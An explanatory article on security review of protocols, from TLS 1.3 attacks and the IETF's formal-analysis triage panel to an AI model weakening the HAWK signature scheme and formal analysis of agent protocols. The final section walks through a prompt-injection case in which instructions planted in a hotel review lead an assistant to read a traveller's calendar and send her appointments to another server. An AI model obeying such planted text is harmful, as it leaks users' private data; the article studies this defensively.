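The group had known about the timing difference that Lucky 13 exploited, but thought it too small to matter. The repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. Van der Merwe concludes that people who worked with TLS usually wanted to see a working attack before replacing a weak part. Compatibility also held them back. Although a safer padding method existed, TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the one exploited in the 1998 attack because older versions used it.

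Even good security fixes spread slowly. In February 2018, about 3.5% of some 150,000 monitored websites still supported SSL version 2, which the IETF had deprecated in 2011.

The tools for analysing a protocol this large were immature, few academics took part, and hardly anyone had shown a practical attack before 2009, so the group wasn't simply careless.

### Inviting researchers in

The first draft of TLS 1.3 appeared in April 2014. The group removed many of the features that researchers had attacked and made the protocol easier to analyse. TLS 1.2 had used the same keys for the end of the handshake and for the user's data, so researchers couldn't study the two parts separately. TLS 1.3 gave each part its own keys.

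Security proofs did not always carry over to the standard. The group based draft 7 on OPTLS, which its designers, Krawczyk and Wee, had analysed in detail. OPTLS relied on a type of certificate that few websites used. The group considered letting a site use its ordinary key to sign a long-term key of the required type, but an attacker who obtained one such signature could have impersonated the site for a long time. The group instead decided to have sites sign something new in every handshake, which is slower but limits the damage.

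In February 2016 the Internet Society held a workshop called "TLS Ready or Not?", where researchers, engineers and members of the group assessed the current draft. Some teams had written mathematical proofs by hand. Others had used programs such as Tamarin, later used on EMV, to search for harmful sequences of messages. Still others had written working TLS software that a computer could check against a model. Two more workshops followed. The protocol had changed by the time of each one, and a new draft could make an analysis out of date within months.

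Van der Merwe considers the process a success, but she took part in it and did two internships at Mozilla with Eric Rescorla, the editor of TLS 1.3. Better tools and more academic interest arrived at about the same time as the new process, so it is hard to say how much the process itself achieved. The best evidence that it helped is a flaw that researchers found and the group fixed before release.

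### The login attack of 2016

Websites normally prove their identity to users, but TLS also lets users prove theirs with a certificate. The group planned to let a site request that certificate after the connection had started. In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) added the planned feature to their Tamarin model of draft 10 and found an attack.

Suppose a doctor uses one certificate to log in to both a hospital's records and a medical forum, and a criminal runs the forum.

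1. The doctor connects to the forum, and the forum connects to the hospital. Each connection leaves the two sides with a shared key that lets them reconnect quickly later. The doctor and the forum share key 1, and the forum and the hospital share key 2.
2. The doctor reconnects to the forum and sends a random number. The forum reconnects to the hospital using the same number.
3. The hospital replies with its own random number and a "Finished" message, a check on the handshake that it calculates with key 2. The forum passes on the number but recalculates the check with key 1. It does the same in reverse with the doctor's Finished message.
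4. The forum asks the hospital for a patient's file, and the hospital asks it to log in with a certificate. The forum passes this request to the doctor.
5. The doctor signs a hash of her handshake with the forum. The hash leaves out the Finished messages, so it is identical to the hash of the forum's handshake with the hospital.
6. The forum sends her signature to the hospital, which accepts the forum as the doctor.

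Draft 11 included the Finished messages in what the user signs. The two connections have different keys, so their Finished messages differ, and a signature made for the forum fails at the hospital.

Somebody had already suggested this change, but according to Cremers and colleagues, the group hadn't known that security depended on it. Without the analysis, the group could reasonably have treated the change as optional. Another team analysed draft 10 at the same time and found it secure, presumably because the new login feature wasn't yet officially part of the draft.

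The workshop slides by Cremers and colleagues show that they had already moved on to draft 11. So the group fixed the flaw before any website had to change its software. But the analysis took a lot of expert work, because Tamarin couldn't complete the proofs by itself. The researchers had to inspect partial proofs and write hints to guide it.

### Four years and a missed case

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, after draft 28 and more than four years of work. Part of the delay came from firewalls and other network equipment that dropped connections they didn't recognise. Browser makers discovered this problem by trying drafts on real networks, and the group eventually made the new handshake look like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection. Formal analysis couldn't have predicted the problem, because it lay in other companies' products.

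TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reproduces an objection from the American banking industry that TLS 1.3 would prevent firms from passively monitoring their own networks.

The wait was bearable because websites could keep using TLS 1.2. But Google had created some competitive pressure in 2013 by showing that its own protocol could start sending data sooner.

In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on the finished TLS 1.3 standard, called Selfie. TLS 1.3 lets two devices identify each other using a secret key they already share instead of certificates. Suppose two backup servers share a key and either can start a connection. The first server connects to the second to check whether it has a copy of a file. An attacker sends the first server's messages back to it, so it completes the handshake with itself. It then answers its own query, treats the reply as confirmation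 that the second server has a copy, and deletes the only one.

The attacker doesn't need the key. Earlier proofs hadn't covered a device that used the same key both to start and to accept connections. This type of attack was old, and René Struik had raised it six years earlier in his review of Dragonfly. An experienced reader with a list of common attacks might have noticed the case that the formal models left out.

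### The triage panel and its critics

People keep proposing extensions to TLS 1.3, and each could invalidate the earlier proofs. In *Proposal*, Connolly (2024) suggested a panel to help the TLS Working Group decide which changes needed formal analysis. The group set up the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), whose goal, according to the group's *tls-fatt*, is to keep the protocol's cryptographic assurance high as it evolves. According to the IETF's *TLS FATT* slides, the chairs manage the membership, which is public, and each draft has a contact person on the panel. The panel deliberates in private and advises the group, which makes the decision.

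One of the first drafts the panel considered was a revision of RFC 8773, which combines certificates with keys that the two sides already share. In *Consensus call for RFC8773bis Formal Analysis Requirement* (2024), participants debated whether the group should require formal analysis of the draft. They also discussed how open the panel was. One participant wrote that the panel was not anonymous and had supplied its members' complete input, and someone replied that all of that input had been on the mailing list since May.

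Muhammad Usama Sardar, who complained at the Vienna plenary about the work that AI-written drafts create, has proposed changes to the process in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026). The draft lists difficulties in contacting the panel and getting timely answers, and Sardar wants to stop other groups from extending TLS without going through the panel. In an April version, Sardar also complained that people weren't following the process. Sardar still calls the panel a "historic change", but points out that few people know formal methods, that the tools are hard to learn, and that the rules don't divide the work between a draft's authors and its analysts. These complaints come from one participant's personal draft, but they suggest that even the group that made TLS 1.3 has trouble finding enough analysts for routine changes.

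### HAWK: found weak before adoption

NIST holds open competitions to test cryptography before adopting it. In 2022 it asked for new digital signature methods that could withstand attacks by quantum computers. Teams submitted 50 by June 2023, and NIST accepted 40 for the first round, according to NIST slides (2025). Fourteen reached the second round in October 2024.

Even NIST had to ask for reviewers. In December, Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their proofs. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced the remaining candidates in May. One was HAWK, which produces signatures efficiently but relies on a fairly new mathematical problem. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes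 NIST as saying that HAWK needed "a more complete understanding" of its security assumptions.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then found an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the researcher who worked with it wasn't an expert in this type of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea too early, but another pursued it and succeeded.

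HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the lattice that lets an attacker search a lattice with about half as many dimensions instead. Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength in half, because HAWK would need keys twice as long to compensate. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) reports that the estimated computation needed for an attack, measured in bits, fell by less than half.

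| Version | Operations before | Operations after | Reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |

Each bit of security lost halves the work an attack requires, so the work needed to attack HAWK-512 fell by a factor of 2^42, or about four trillion. The attack was still far beyond any real computer. The researchers recovered a key only from HAWK-256, a small version, which took a few hours on one server. Using longer keys to compensate would have removed most of HAWK's advantage over its rivals.

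Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public post; nobody had to replace a product.

A second problem with HAWK, reported in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026), was that its reference software barely checked whether a public key was valid. This contradicted the designers' claim that HAWK had certain extra protections against keys an attacker had chosen.

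### Whether AI ends the shortage of reviewers

In the HAWK attack, the model applied known tools more thoroughly than the human reviewers had. Cryptography Engineering (2026) stresses that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. AI should be able to do much more of this kind of work, and $100,000 is a small sum for Google or Mastercard, so a large sponsor would now struggle to argue that it couldn't find anyone to look for flaws.

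An agent protocol's maintainers may still have trouble finding people to check a model's findings. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code. When Anthropic also used the model on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher, it found a better attack in a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that the attack was right. The maintainers could receive hundreds of plausible reports and have to investigate each one.

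A review that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Claude at first said there was nothing to find in AES, and it made progress only after a researcher insisted that it keep trying. The $100,000 was the cost of finding one attack, and a sponsor can't infer from it how much to spend on review before trusting a design that survives.

AI can also help with formal analysis. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MASTA*, built a system in which AI agents read a plain-English description of a protocol, write a Tamarin model and run it. They tested it on 10 small protocols and 139 altered versions. The system averaged 21 minutes per task, whereas people needed more than six months to model EMV. Tamarin rejected a relevant security property in all 38 versions with a planted flaw.

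The models themselves were less reliable. On average, only 70% of the security properties that the agents wrote matched the experts' versions. A faulty model can also fail a security test for the wrong reason, and the system still got credit for catching the flaw. The researchers chose only protocols that Tamarin could analyse without help in ten minutes, a condition TLS 1.3 did not meet. For now, such a system could give an expert a useful first draft and a list of suspected flaws.

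Attackers can use the same tools, and they have less to check than designers, who have to consider every method of attack. An attacker needs only one that works and can test it by trying it. Mythos Preview wasn't on public sale when it found the HAWK attack, but others will have models just as capable before long. Other models can already do some of this work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a test of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier designs and six to twelve full-strength ones.

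This makes early review more important, because once companies adopt a flawed protocol, attackers can search for the flaw until the last company upgrades.

### What a proof can cover in an agent protocol

A formal model needs precise rules, and agent protocols provide them for only part of what happens. A program can calculate exactly whether a signature is valid, but nobody can write a similar rule for when an AI model will treat a hotel review as true.

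| Question about the hotel booking | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does an access token for the calendar work anywhere else? | Formal analysis |
| Can an agent in the chain change the signed €600 limit? | Formal analysis |
| What is the most that a hijacked assistant could spend? | Formal analysis, if the model treats the assistant as an attacker |
| Will the assistant follow an instruction in a guest review? | Repeated tests of a particular AI model |
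| Does the traveller understand what she is approving? | Tests with real users |

The third question is the most useful for agents because an analyst can answer it without predicting how the assistant will behave. She can assume that the assistant may send any message its credentials allow, and check whether the other parties' rules still limit the loss. This analysis should catch that AP2's check on repeat purchases is optional.

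Several groups began this work in 2026. Lotfi and colleagues modelled three A2A flaws. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined MCP, A2A and three other protocols, assuming an attacker who can plant instructions in web pages, tool results and messages from other agents. It applied 11 security checks to each protocol. Of the 55 checks, 35 found weaknesses in the specifications, 10 passed and 10 didn't apply.

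Only some of the 35 are violations of a protocol's own rules. Others are missing recommendations, or missing protections that the researchers think a protocol ought to have, such as a complete record of what agents did. The researchers could follow each attack their program found step by step, but the program checked only sequences of up to 12 operations, so a pass doesn't rule out a longer attack. *AgentRFC* (2026) had counted 33 violations in March with a very similar set of 11 principles, so the two totals are probably not independent evidence.

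Zheng and colleagues' more important result came from eight models that each connected two protocols, or two uses of the same one. In these models, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. In the hotel booking, instructions planted in a review could lead the assistant to read the traveller's calendar through one MCP server and include her appointments in a search request to another. Each server would receive a valid request from an assistant with permission to make it. The researchers found that no protocol made anyone responsible for preventing this.

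A designer could add a rule that text from a stranger must never make the assistant read private data and send it elsewhere. Analysts could model this rule if the software labelled where each piece of text came from and enforced the restriction outside the AI model. If the specification relied only on instructing the model to be careful, analysts would have nothing definite to check. *Beyond Message Passing* found that many of the 18 protocols it surveyed leave it to each application to clarify a request or verify a result. Two products that follow the same protocol could therefore need separate analyses.

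Unlike prompt-injection test results, a proof about the enforced limits would still hold if the assistant's maker switched to a new AI model, as long as the surrounding software stayed the same.
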